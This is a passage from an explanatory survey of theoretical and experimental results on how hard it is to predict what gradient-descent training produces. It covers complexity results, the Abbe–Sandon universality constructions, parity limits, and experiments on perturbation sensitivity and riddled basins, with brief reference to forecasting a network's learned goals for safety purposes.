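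P is the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A problem is P-complete if it belongs to P and every other problem in P can be translated into it by an easily parallelised procedure. If anyone found an NC method for one P-complete problem, every problem in P would have one. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, so P-complete problems are mostly thought of as inherently sequential (*Parallel Algorithms Align with Neural Execution*, 2023), but nobody has proved that they are.

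The standard example of a P-complete problem is evaluating a logical circuit on a given input. One training pass through Chatziafratis and colleagues' data evaluates such a circuit. They briefly mention that computing the exact result of one pass through a series of examples is therefore P-complete when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the step number. They claim this only for a single pass because, with a shrinking rate, different passes work at different scales.

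This result is closer to real training than the PSPACE result, because it doesn't need an astronomically long run. It suggests that no general method can replace the chain of updates with a very short sequence of steps, however many chips are available. But it also assumes that an adversary chose the data, and it concerns only the exact weights. It sets no lower limit on the total number of operations, which could in principle be smaller by any constant factor.

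The time savings that P-completeness rules out are also extreme. For 940,000 steps, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square about 400. A method that always needed around the square root of the number of steps, about 970 in this case, would be a major advance and still wouldn't contradict the theory. Strictly, such results are about growth rates and exclude nothing at one particular size. How far one can parallelise the updates of a typical run depends partly on how sensitive the run is to small disturbances, which has to be measured by experiment.

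Similar results exist for running a network rather than training it. *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* (2026) shows that a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state, can solve a P-complete problem if the update is nonlinear and the state can hold enough digits. Such a network can't be run in polylogarithmic depth unless NC equals P. In both settings the difficulty comes from a long chain of nonlinear updates. Gradient descent on least squares has linear updates, which allow matrix shortcuts.

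### Finding a resting point and predicting the one a run reaches

A second line of work studies how hard it is to solve the problem that gradient descent is used to solve. Finding the lowest point of an arbitrary loss is intractable, so theorists study the less demanding problem of finding a point where gradient descent would stop. This is either a point where the gradient is zero, called a stationary point, or a point on the edge of the permitted region where going further downhill would mean leaving the region. Both are called KKT points, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker. In a bounded region at least one always exists, and it is easy to check whether a given point is one.

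*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues, 2020) determined how hard it is to find one, using two classes of problems that always have a solution.

- PLS contains problems that one can solve by local search: keep moving to a better neighbouring solution until there is none.
- PPAD contains problems that one can solve by following a line. Imagine a huge collection of points joined into lines and loops, with a short program that gives the next and the previous point for each. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end.

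Gradient descent is a local search, since each step lowers the loss, and local search problems of this kind belong to the class PLS. It is also a search for a fixed point, where the update changes nothing, and that kind of problem belongs to PPAD. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding such a point, called a KKT point, is complete for the intersection of the two classes, PPAD ∩ PLS, even with only two variables. They also proved that this intersection equals a third class, CLS (for "continuous local search"), which researchers had expected to be smaller.

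Nobody has proved that CLS, the overlap of PPAD and PLS, contains hard problems, but there is good evidence that it does. If every problem in CLS could be solved in polynomial time, then a polynomial-time algorithm could take an instance of one of the hardest PPAD problems and an instance of one of the hardest PLS problems and always solve at least one of the two. Decades of work have produced no such algorithm.

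The hardness appears only at extreme precision, however. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*, repeat the classical argument for why gradient descent is fast at ordinary precision. As long as the gradient has a length of at least ε, a step of suitable size lowers the loss by an amount of order ε²/L, where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. If the loss can fall by at most B in total, the number of steps before the gradient becomes shorter than ε is at most of order

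B × L / ε²

With B and L equal to 1, a tolerance of 0.001 requires about a million steps, and a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ requires about 10⁶⁰. The problem counts as hard because complexity theory measures time against the length of the input, and the second tolerance is only 27 decimal places longer than the first. Hollender and Zampetakis also showed that without a bounded region, the task is complete for all of PLS and therefore at least as hard as the bounded version.

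*The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (2023) proved that finding KKT points of quadratic functions on a box is CLS-complete, using coefficients that could differ by exponentially large factors. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Ioannidis (2026) removed the need for such coefficients in *The Complexity of KKT Points of Quadratic Programs with Polynomially-Bounded Coefficients*. They replaced each tiny coefficient with a chain of extra variables that halves a value at every step, so that after k steps it has shrunk by a factor of 2ᵏ. The function now contains only moderate whole numbers, but its exact KKT points still need very many digits. Developers stop training when the compute budget runs out, usually long before the gradient is zero to 30 decimal places, rather than looking for an exact KKT point.

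These theorems also assume a smooth loss, but ReLU networks have losses with kinks. For such losses, even recognising a stationary point can be hard. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (2026) proves this for a small convolutional network with only one training example. Under a complexity assumption, any general test needs time that grows roughly as a power of the problem's size, with an exponent that rises with the number of trainable parameters.

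For forecasting, the more important distinction is between finding some resting point and finding the one that a given run reaches. The second task can be much harder, as the line-following problem shows. Finding any end other than the known one is the standard PPAD problem, but finding the other end of the line one starts on is PSPACE-complete, as *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains. The contrast is even sharper in linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. Fearnley and colleagues point out that it can be solved in polynomial time, yet the simplex method, a popular way of solving it, can encode arbitrary PSPACE computations in the steps it takes to the answer.

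The same thing happens in game theory. The Lemke–Howson algorithm finds a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) proved that computing any one of the equilibria this algorithm could reach is PSPACE-complete, although finding some equilibrium is only a PPAD problem.

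A safety team that wants to know a network's goals is in the harder position, because it cares about the particular network the developer will train. If two resting points correspond to different goals, finding one of them with little compute doesn't tell the team which goal that network will have. The team doesn't need to know which point the run will reach if nearly all the points it might plausibly reach share the same goal. The theorems don't establish which of these cases applies to neural networks.

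### Hard cases and typical cases

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is also a good example of how poorly a worst-case result may predict typical performance. *The Complexity of the Path-following Solutions of Two-dimensional Sperner/Brouwer Functions* (2015) calls it a "paradox" that the algorithm is efficient in practice although its solutions are so hard to compute in theory. Hard games exist, but people evidently don't usually run the algorithm on them.

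There are also proven limits on what gradient descent can learn. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the bits in a hidden subset of its input are 1. A small network can represent any parity perfectly, but gradient descent cannot learn parities in general in a polynomial number of steps. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a partly correct guess about the subset does no better than chance, and the gradient contains almost no information about which subset is correct. For SGD on small batches, the proof requires limits on batch size and numerical precision.

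Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, note that networks nevertheless learn practical tasks well, so these tasks must have some structure that parities lack. They looked for the difference in tree tensor networks, simplified models that can represent parities but are easier to analyse. They proved that, even for hard targets, these models have no bad local minima (valleys where training gets stuck), provided that one considers only minima whose weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. The loss does have very flat saddle points, where the gradient vanishes but a way down still exists. For a parity of n bits, the first descending term of the loss near a half-learned solution has order at least n/2, which could make the way down extremely slow to find. Their theorems concern the average loss over all inputs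 and targets that the model can represent exactly, so they may not carry over to ordinary networks.

Parity is also an example of a task that is hard to learn but whose training outcome is easy to forecast. For a network trained on a parity of 200 randomly chosen bits out of 400, theory already gives a good forecast with almost no computation. After any feasible amount of training, the network will still do no better than chance on new inputs. Runs that are hard to forecast would have to be ones where training succeeds but the result depends on a long chain of intermediate steps. Chatziafratis and colleagues proved that such chains can exist, but they designed every example by hand. Nobody has shown that ordinary text produces them.

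## Networks whose training can carry out any efficient learning algorithm

Chatziafratis and colleagues hid a computation in hand-made training examples. One can also hide a computation in the network and leave the examples alone. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that this works for every efficient learning algorithm, provided that SGD uses one example per step:

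If some algorithm can learn a class of yes-or-no functions from random examples in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network with specially built starting weights that SGD trains to almost the same accuracy in a polynomial number of steps.

The learner knows the class of functions but not which function in it produced the labels. For instance, it may know that every label is the parity of some subset of the input bits, without knowing the subset. The starting weights may depend on the class but not on the function that produced the labels. If they could depend on that function, the theorem would be trivial, because one could start with a network that already computes it.

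This theorem requires an unusual starting point for training, but unlike the PSPACE result, it doesn't require an adversary to choose the examples or an exponentially long run.

### How the network stores and changes its memory

A learning algorithm that takes examples one at a time repeats the same operation on each, computing new contents for its memory from the example and the old contents. After enough examples, it uses the memory to label new inputs. To imitate this, a network needs a circuit that computes the new contents and a memory that gradient descent can rewrite.

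Gradient descent would normally change the circuit's weights too, and break it. Abbe and Sandon prevent this with an activation function that outputs 2 for any input above 1.5 and −2 for any input below −1.5. In the circuit, 2 stands for true and −2 for false. An AND unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 2, which gives 2 if both are true, −2 if only one is, and −6 if neither is. The activation function is flat at all three totals, so a slight change in the weights doesn't change the output. The gradient for these weights is therefore exactly zero, and the circuit never changes.

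Each memory bit is the sign of one weight. Two paths lead from that weight to the network's output, and the circuit can block either or both. When both are blocked, the gradient for the weight is zero and the bit doesn't change. When one is open and the network's output is wrong, the gradient is not zero. Abbe and Sandon chose the weights and the learning rate so that a single step then reverses the sign of each weight on the open path without changing its size.

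Nothing can be written to memory when the network's output is correct, because the loss and the gradient are both zero. The circuit also has to compute what to write before the label is available. Abbe and Sandon therefore add a random bit to each input as a guess at the label. The circuit computes what the memory should contain if the guess is right, opens the paths for the bits that need to flip, and makes the network output the opposite of the guess.

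| Guess | Network's output | True label | Effect on memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | output wrong, so the gradient writes the new contents |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | output right, so nothing changes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | output wrong, so the gradient writes the new contents |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | output right, so nothing changes |

Training uses only half the examples, so it needs about twice as many as the original algorithm. The used half is selected purely by chance, so it is still a fair sample. Once the memory holds enough examples, the circuit blocks all the paths and the network starts giving its best answer.

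Parity is an example of what such a network can learn. If you combine two inputs bit by bit, putting a 1 wherever they differ, the label of the result follows from their labels by the same rule. For example, if 110 has label 1 and 011 has label 0, then 101 must have label 1. A learner that has stored enough independent examples can therefore label every other input. For 400-bit inputs, the network needs about 160,000 bits of memory and about 800 examples. Ordinary training from a random start would make no progress on a parity of 200 of those bits.

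Abbe and Sandon also built a version that tolerates noise. Each step may disturb every weight by up to 1/(n²t), where n is the number of input bits and t the number of steps. Errors in the weights tend to grow whenever a bit flips, so they had to redesign the memory to change each bit only once. The proof also requires the total disturbance to any memory weight over the whole run to stay below about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶, which is dozens of orders of magnitude smaller than the rounding errors in ordinary computer arithmetic.

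### A lower limit on the cost of forecasting

The algorithm that the network imitates could ignore its examples, run an arbitrary program, and store "answer 1 to everything" or "answer 0 to everything", depending on the program's result. That result could also determine whether the cart learns to follow yellow objects or head for loading doors. In the worst case, predicting a learned goal can be as hard as predicting any other result of a computation. Coarse forecasts were more feasible for the support vector machine because its approximate loss stayed easy to compute.

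This gives a lower limit on the cost of a fully general forecasting method. Suppose that imitating t steps of a program takes tᶜ operations of training, and call this training cost T. A method that forecast every such run in far fewer than t operations would also predict every program's result much faster than running it, which the time hierarchy theorem rules out. On some runs, the method must therefore cost at least about

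t = T^(1/c)

apart from a logarithmic factor. For the 70-billion-parameter run with T = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit depends heavily on c:

| c | Lowest possible forecasting cost (FLOP) | Share of the training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10²² | 1 in 180 |
| 1.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 190 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10¹² | 1 in 2.5 trillion |

With c = 2, the limit is less compute than it takes to read each training token once. A GPU doing 400 trillion operations per second would reach it in about 6 milliseconds. Ruling out a forecast that uses a thousandth of the training compute would require c to be below about 1.14.

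The exponent c depends on how one arranges the program. Every training step runs the whole network, including all its memory. If a program takes t steps, one per example, and may fill t bits of memory, then training takes at least on the order of t × t operations, so c is about 2. Programs that use little memory would take less computation to imitate, but the time hierarchy theorem doesn't guarantee that hard programs of this kind exist. One could also unroll the program into a huge circuit and run it on a single example, which brings c close to 1. But the hard computation then happens in fixed wiring during one pass through the network, so this would show that some networks take a lot of computation to run, not that gradient descent is hard to predict.

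Like the limits on parallel training, this limit is asymptotic, so it concerns only growth rates. Abbe and Sandon note that their noise-free network needs at least 10⁷⁹ memory units. One pass through it would take more than 10⁵⁴ times as many operations as the entire 70-billion-parameter run. They attribute this size to their activation function, which cubes small numbers, and estimate that a gentler one would reduce the minimum to about 1,000 memory units.

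Another of their results depends even more on enormous inputs. They describe a single network that can learn every class learnable within a fixed polynomial budget. It tries all learning algorithms whose descriptions have at most log log n bits, where n is the input size, and keeps the most accurate. Any given algorithm fits within this limit once n is large enough. But for an input of a trillion bits, the limit is about 5 bits, which is too short for any useful program.

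### What averages over many examples conceal

The imitation works because SGD with one example per step can use the details of that example. Full-batch gradient descent averages over all the data, which can hide those details. Theorists study this with statistical queries, a model of learning that Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, each query returns the average of some quantity over the data, with a small error, and the algorithm never receives individual examples. Kearns's results imply that such an algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn parities.

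Abbe and Sandon proved a similar limit for gradient descent that averages over all possible inputs. Their result covers any polynomial-size network, any starting weights and up to 2^(n/10) steps, with random noise added to each update. For large enough n, the trained network's accuracy on a random parity is at most 2^(−n/10) above one half. If n = 400 is large enough, a trillion steps raise accuracy above one half by less than one trillionth. At this size, the noise can have a standard deviation of about one millionth.

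Their proof measures how much the functions in a class resemble one another. With outputs of +1 and −1, the "cross-predictability" of a class is

CP = average over F and F′ of (average over x of F(x) × F′(x))²

where F and F′ are two functions drawn independently from the class. For two different parities the product averages zero, so CP is just the chance of drawing the same parity twice. For parities of 3 bits out of 400, this is about 1 in 10 million, and for parities of 200 bits it is about 1 in 10¹¹⁹. With a polynomial budget and this kind of noise, full-batch gradient descent can learn random parities of k bits only if k stays fixed while n grows.

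*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) showed that the contrast between SGD and full-batch descent depends on precision. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and ρ the size of the rounding error in the gradient. If b × ρ is below 1/8, SGD can imitate any learning algorithm that works from samples. If b is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than statistical-query algorithms can. Full-batch descent on a fixed set of m examples can also imitate any algorithm that works from samples if ρ is below 1/(8m), which takes about 23 bits of precision for a million examples. This is possible because a single example shifts the average gradient by about one part in m, and a suitably designed network can detect that shift if the rounding is fine enough.

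Abbe and colleagues note that people often train deep networks with only a few bits of precision. With an error of 1/256, training can imitate any efficient learning algorithm if batches have fewer than 32 examples, and the statistical-query limit applies to batches well above 65,000 × log(n). Neither result covers a batch of 2,000 text sequences.

These limits on learning don't make training easier to predict in the worst case. Abbe and colleagues also proved that SGD can imitate any statistical-query algorithm, whatever the batch size. Such an algorithm can ignore the answers to its queries and run an arbitrary program. So someone who chooses the starting weights can still build a hard computation into a run with large batches and coarse rounding, even if that run could never learn parity.

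### What a random start rules out

In practice, developers begin training from random weights, which contain no hidden program. Abbe and Boix-Adserà (2022), in *On the non-universality of deep learning*, study how this restricts what networks learn. They consider changing the data by reordering the input bits, or flipping some of them, the same way in every example. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, learns the changed data just as well as the original if its starting weights are drawn independently from a symmetric distribution. So if training can learn one function, it can also learn every function that these changes produce from it. If those functions are too varied for training to learn them all, it can't learn the original function either.

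Abbe and Boix-Adserà determine exactly which functions of d bits such networks can learn better than trivially in polynomial time using gradient descent with a little noise. These are the functions with a noticeable correlation with a parity of very few bits or of nearly all d bits. Two layers are enough to learn all of them this well, and adding more layers doesn't make any other functions learnable in this sense.

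They also have a result for SGD itself. Let each input be +1 or −1, and let the label be the remainder when the sum of the inputs is divided by 8, plus some random noise. This function can be written in one line of code. But flipping the signs of an unknown set of inputs makes it at least as hard to learn as parities with noisy labels, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible. If that is true, SGD cannot learn the function in polynomial time with a fully connected network and normally distributed starting weights.

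In an earlier experiment, described in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images of a 13 × 13 grid with randomly blackened squares, each labelled by whether the number of black squares was even or odd. The network learned all the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Symmetry may not fully explain this failure, because the later theorem's learnable exceptions include the parity of all the bits, which stays the same when the bits are reordered. The small number of images or the particular network probably mattered too.

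Abbe and Sandon didn't expect the same trouble with real images and sounds. They argue that the objects in a photograph are correlated with whether it was taken outdoors, which is correlated with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network's output is probably already slightly correlated with that pixel's colour, so gradient descent can start from that correlation.

Ordinary training doesn't look much like the construction. As Abbe and Boix-Adserà point out, successful networks don't rely on carefully assigned starting weights. Developers also use large batches and don't tune the learning rate so that one step exactly reverses a weight. The memory had to be redesigned to tolerate tiny amounts of noise, which suggests that such a mechanism is unlikely to arise by accident.

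But the theorems about random starts restrict which functions a network can learn, and give little information about how complicated its path through training is. They also depend on the architecture. For transformers without information about token positions, Abbe and Boix-Adserà mention only a symmetry in the order of the tokens, so the results for fully connected networks don't simply carry over. The theorems also don't cover later stages such as reinforcement learning, which start from trained weights. The construction proves that some weights can direct later updates in ways that are hard to predict, and nobody has shown that the plentiful structure in trained weights can't do the same.

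### Training as a search for programs

Zach Furman proposes in *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) that deep learning works because it searches for simple programs that explain the data. A program, in his sense, is a solution made of small steps, each of which uses only a few inputs. He compares this search to Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry out that method, and even approximations take exponential time, but Furman suspects that gradient descent reaches similar results with much less computation. He says that many researchers at leading laboratories have had the same idea.

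His most direct evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. Researchers trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, using about 30% of the possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs. Much later it began to answer the remaining pairs correctly, and around the same time its weights came to represent numbers as positions on a circle and to add them with trigonometric identities. In InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, a unit that responds to dog heads gets its input from units that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

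Furman also cites less direct evidence. An image network that can memorise random labels still generalises well when trained on real ones, so its size alone can't explain what it learns. Networks with different seeds or designs also tend to develop similar internal representations. He thinks a preference for simple programs would explain both findings.

The evidence shows that some networks learn something like a program, but not that networks generally do. Furman acknowledges that such clear results are rare and attributes this to the tools used to study networks. He compares using them to measuring a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, which would reveal little about its software. He may be right, but if missing evidence can be blamed on the tools, the hypothesis is hard to refute. He also acknowledges that nobody can say exactly where one program ends and another begins, because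 weights vary continuously, and that nobody knows how gradient descent could find good programs so quickly.

One commenter, Artemy, argued that a network is already a program and that the claim is really about simple functions, since two programs that compute the same function generalise equally well. Furman replied that the program still matters during training, because two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients and go on to learn different things. Another commenter, who had done a PhD in a program synthesis laboratory, found the term "program synthesis" misleading because it already refers to a set of techniques for generating programs, but after Furman explained what he meant, wondered who would disagree with it.

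A third commenter, Mixa, brought up parity and a related image task in which the label combines the answers to k simple questions about pictures. As Mixa recalled the experiment, training stopped working at around k = 4, but reached k = 20 when the network also received the answers to the individual questions. Furman agreed that gradient descent misses some short programs, and mentioned work suggesting that what a network learns early affects what it can learn later.

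In Abbe and Sandon's theorem, training carries out a program that someone wrote beforehand. In Furman's hypothesis, training instead produces a program that nobody wrote. Evidence that networks learn programs is therefore not evidence that their training is as hard to predict as an arbitrary computation.

If anything, a strong preference for simple programs would make forecasting easier, because the outcome would depend mostly on the data and less on small accidents during the run. For the addition task, one could forecast without any training that the network will eventually get the remaining pairs right. But for most data, nobody knows the simplest program, and searching for it directly could take far longer than the training run. A small pilot run might find it, unless the program only becomes learnable at a larger scale. If early learning affects later learning, the forecaster may also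 need to know the order in which the network learns things.

Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it, and another commenter, Alex, pointed out that anything complicated can count as simple if the language is changed. "Follow yellow objects" and "head for loading doors" are both short in English. Predicting which of them the cart will learn requires knowing which is simpler for its network to represent and for gradient descent to reach, and the hypothesis doesn't yet provide a way to calculate this.

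## Experiments that slightly disturb a training run

Chatziafratis and colleagues, like Abbe and Sandon, proved their results for training runs they had designed themselves. Nobody has a comparable proof for ordinary runs, but researchers can measure how much the result changes when they disturb a run slightly. These measurements matter for forecasting because methods that use less computation than the run usually approximate it, and an approximation acts like a small disturbance. If small disturbances change some property of the result, a slightly inaccurate simulation will probably get that property wrong.

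### Copying a run and comparing the copies

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network up to step t.
2. Copy it, and either change the copy's weights slightly or give it a different data order from then on.
3. Finish training both networks.
4. Compare the results.

Repeating this for different values of t shows when the run is sensitive. With t = 0, the disturbance affects the starting weights.

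Researchers compare the finished networks in several ways. One is weight distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. It is easy to compute, but many different sets of weights give the same function, so a large distance may not mean that the networks behave differently.

The loss barrier indicates whether two networks lie in the same low-loss region, or basin. Call the two sets of weights W and W′, and the loss L. One mixes the weights in proportions α between 0 and 1 and finds the largest value of

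L(αW + (1−α)W′) − αL(W) − (1−α)L(W′)

For example, if both networks have a loss of 0.1 and the network halfway between them has a loss of 2.1, the barrier is at least 2. Researchers usually take a barrier near zero to mean that the networks share a basin.

Weight symmetries can make a barrier misleading. Swapping two units in a layer leaves the learned function unchanged. But if one unit detects horizontal edges and the other detects vertical ones, averaging the weights of the original and swapped networks makes both units respond to a blend of the two, and the loss of the averaged network may be high. Researchers therefore also try reordering one network's units to match the other's before they measure the barrier.

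Churn is the share of inputs on which the two networks give different predictions. It compares the learned functions directly, but only on the inputs tested.

### When the data order stops mattering

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues used this method on image classifiers. They gave the two copies different data orders and different random alterations of the images, and called a run stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points of classification error.

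Only the smallest network was stable when copied at the very start of training. For all the others, the error along the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. But every network became stable well before the end of training.

| Network | Images | Share of training before the run was stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 1.5% |
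| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (larger photographs) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the barriers were the same when Frankle and colleagues trained every pair of copies for the full number of steps, whatever the value of t. So in those two networks, the result wasn't due to later copies having fewer steps in which to drift apart. The stabilisation times in the table are based on error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 didn't become stable at any of the times they tried.

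### How small a disturbance can be

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) looked for the smallest disturbance that still changes the result. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 500 passes through the data, then repeated the run with one starting weight changed in its last binary digit, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes, one network classified 41% of the test images correctly and the other 31%. By the end, both classified about 90% correctly.

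Across 100 runs with such one-bit changes, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average. When Summers and Dinneen varied the starting weights, the data order and every other source of randomness together, the figure was 10.7%. In a small language model, one-bit changes gave 17.7% disagreement and all the sources together gave 17.4%.

In networks without a hidden layer, whose loss is convex, a one-bit change never altered any test predictions. Adding one hidden layer made training sensitive to such changes.

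Summers and Dinneen also kept all the random choices identical for the first 50 passes and let them vary afterwards. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as before, and the variation fell only gradually as they extended the identical period. Frankle and colleagues found that a similar network was stable after 3% of training. The two results need not conflict, because the measures differ, and two networks can share a basin while classifying many images differently.

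### One changed weight, early and late

In both studies, part of the disturbance came from randomness that continued for the rest of the run. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed this randomness by giving both copies the same data in the same order after a single change to the weights. This let them vary the disturbance's size and timing separately. They reported its size as an approximate percentage of the size of the network's starting weights.

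Kwok and colleagues found that a disturbance of 0.01% at the start of training reliably sent a ResNet-20 to a different basin. Changing a single weight was enough, even by an amount well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. When they applied the same disturbance 0.5% of the way through training (about step 125 of 25,000), the barriers were much smaller. Halfway through, only disturbances of about 10% still produced a barrier.

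Kwok and colleagues tried to remove the barriers by reordering units and found no improvement. A better matching method might still succeed, because theirs finds only an approximate match. But the same method lowers barriers between networks that start from different random weights, so they think the disturbed networks really learn different functions. The networks' internal signals also differed more when the barrier was higher, which supports this view.

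Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start (a longer warm-up) made training more stable, and so did using a wider network with fewer layers. Doing both helped further but didn't eliminate the sensitivity to small disturbances at the start of training.

The name "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where the distance between two nearby paths typically grows exponentially:

distance after t steps ≈ initial distance × e^(λt)

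Here λ measures how fast disturbances grow. Kwok and colleagues found that neither the weight distance nor the barrier grew exponentially during training. The curves were also nearly identical for large and small disturbances, whereas under the formula a disturbance that starts a thousand times smaller would stay a thousand times smaller at every step. They leave the cause open. Until someone explains it, one can't measure λ early in a run and use the formula to calculate how far apart two runs will end up.

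### Disturbing the fine-tuning of pre-trained networks

Developers often fine-tune a network that has already learned from a large body of data, which means training it further on a narrower task. Kwok and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of image, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When the network was well trained before fine-tuning, even a 1% disturbance at the start of fine-tuning left no measurable barrier.

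The weights still moved far apart. The final weights were 39.4 apart after a disturbance of 0.001%, and 40.4 apart after one a thousand times larger. In this example, a forecaster with a tiny error in the weights could predict which basin the final weights would be in, but not the weights themselves.

For language models, longer pre-training sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a model widely used for classifying text, from versions saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On a task called QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the last version had the largest barriers. It was also the most accurate, at 91% compared with 84% for the earliest version. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with a billion parameters, on school mathematics problems, longer pre-training again reduced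 stability in some cases. They suspect the models had fitted their pre-training data too closely, but they didn't establish the cause.

These results matter for alignment because developers shape much of a language model's behaviour after pre-training. They suggest that developers have to measure how stable fine-tuning is for each model and task.

### Riddled basins

*Riddled basin geometry sets fundamental limits to predictability and reproducibility* (Ly and Gong, 2025) offers an explanation, based on basins of attraction, for why even one-bit changes have such large effects. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training leads to that outcome. A basin is riddled if every neighbourhood of every point in it, however small, contains a substantial share of starting weights that lead elsewhere.

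They demonstrate this with a network that has only four weights, u₁, u₂, v₁ and v₂:

output = ½ × [v₁ × tanh(√2 × u₁ × x) + v₂ × tanh(√2 × u₂ × x)]

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Ly and Gong trained this network on eight random data points, using all eight at every step, so nothing in the run was random after the start.

If the network's two hidden units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical throughout training. The weights of such networks form a plane in the four-dimensional space of weights. Networks whose two units have exactly opposite weights form a second plane, and training that starts on either plane never leaves it. Most runs with random starting weights end up near one of the two planes.

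With a large learning rate, the weights on a plane can keep jumping chaotically instead of settling. A network close to the plane moves towards it on average, but some parts of the plane push it away. In the paper's first version, a network moved away from the plane in about 25% of stretches of 32 steps, and in 0.8% of stretches of 512 steps. If the network keeps moving away for long enough, it escapes to the other plane or its weights grow without limit. Ly and Gong argue that starting points from which this can happen lie arbitrarily close to every point that leads to the first plane.

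They measure the consequence with an uncertainty exponent, φ. Let f(ε) be the probability that two runs end differently when their starting weights differ by up to ε. For small ε,

f(ε) is proportional to ε^φ

To halve this probability, one has to make ε smaller by a factor of 2^(1/φ).

| Exponent φ | How much more precision halves the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 (a smooth boundary between outcomes) | 2 times |
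| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.080 | about 5,800 times |
| 0.0126 | about 8 × 10²³ times |

The four-weight model has an exponent of 0.080 in the revised version of the paper (2026). Each halving of the uncertainty therefore takes 12.5 more binary digits of precision in the starting weights. An ordinary 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, which is not quite enough for two halvings. The first version of the paper gave an exponent of 0.0126, so the exact figure is not very reliable, but both values are far below 1.

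Ly and Gong then trained a more realistic network tens of thousands of times. It was a VGG-12 cut down to 12,036 weights, trained on MNIST digits with half the training labels deliberately wrong. They kept the data order fixed and ran the main test on processors that give exactly the same result every time. They defined the outcome by which units in the last hidden layer had shrunk to almost nothing, and one map of starting weights showed 1,772 different outcomes. Over ten orders of magnitude in ε, the exponent was 0.000, with an error of 0.002, so more precision brought no detectable gain. Similarly, churn levelled off near 2.9% as the disturbances became smaller.

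No experiment can show that a pattern continues to infinitely small scales. In a version without wrong labels, churn dropped suddenly to zero at the smallest disturbances, which Ly and Gong attribute to the limits of computer arithmetic. The evidence for riddling in larger networks is also indirect. Ly and Gong cite the fact that one-bit changes have as much effect as new seeds. This is expected if the exponent is near zero, but other mechanisms might produce the same pattern.

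### Thin and fat boundaries

In a different kind of experiment, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) varied training settings, such as the learning rate, and mapped where training converges and where it diverges. The boundary between the two regions is fractal, so it shows more detail at every magnification.

Ly and Gong classify this boundary as an ordinary, "skinny" fractal because it has no area. A randomly chosen setting almost certainly lies some distance from it, and all settings within that distance give the same result, so knowing the setting precisely enough is sufficient to tell which side it is on. The boundary of a riddled basin is a "fat" fractal, which takes up a positive share of the space. A randomly chosen starting point therefore has a real chance of lying where every neighbourhood contains points with other outcomes, and no finite precision is enough to predict the result there.

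The outcomes also differ in importance. Sohl-Dickstein's map separates runs that work from runs that fail, whereas Ly and Gong's VGG-12 networks all worked about equally well, except for a group whose weights shrank towards zero and whose performance was no better than chance.

### Smaller learning rates

Ly and Gong removed most of the sensitivity by lowering the learning rate. In the four-weight model, they found no riddling at a rate of 0.1, a mixture of riddled and ordinary regions at 1, and full riddling at 2.7. For the VGG-12 trained without wrong labels, lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduced churn from 3.5% to about 0.4%.

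This can make the network worse. When trained with wrong labels, the VGG-12 learned fastest and classified new images best on average at a learning rate of 0.1, where training was also highly sensitive. Ly and Gong conjecture that good performance generally requires giving up reproducibility, but they found no such trade-off when the VGG-12 was trained without wrong labels.

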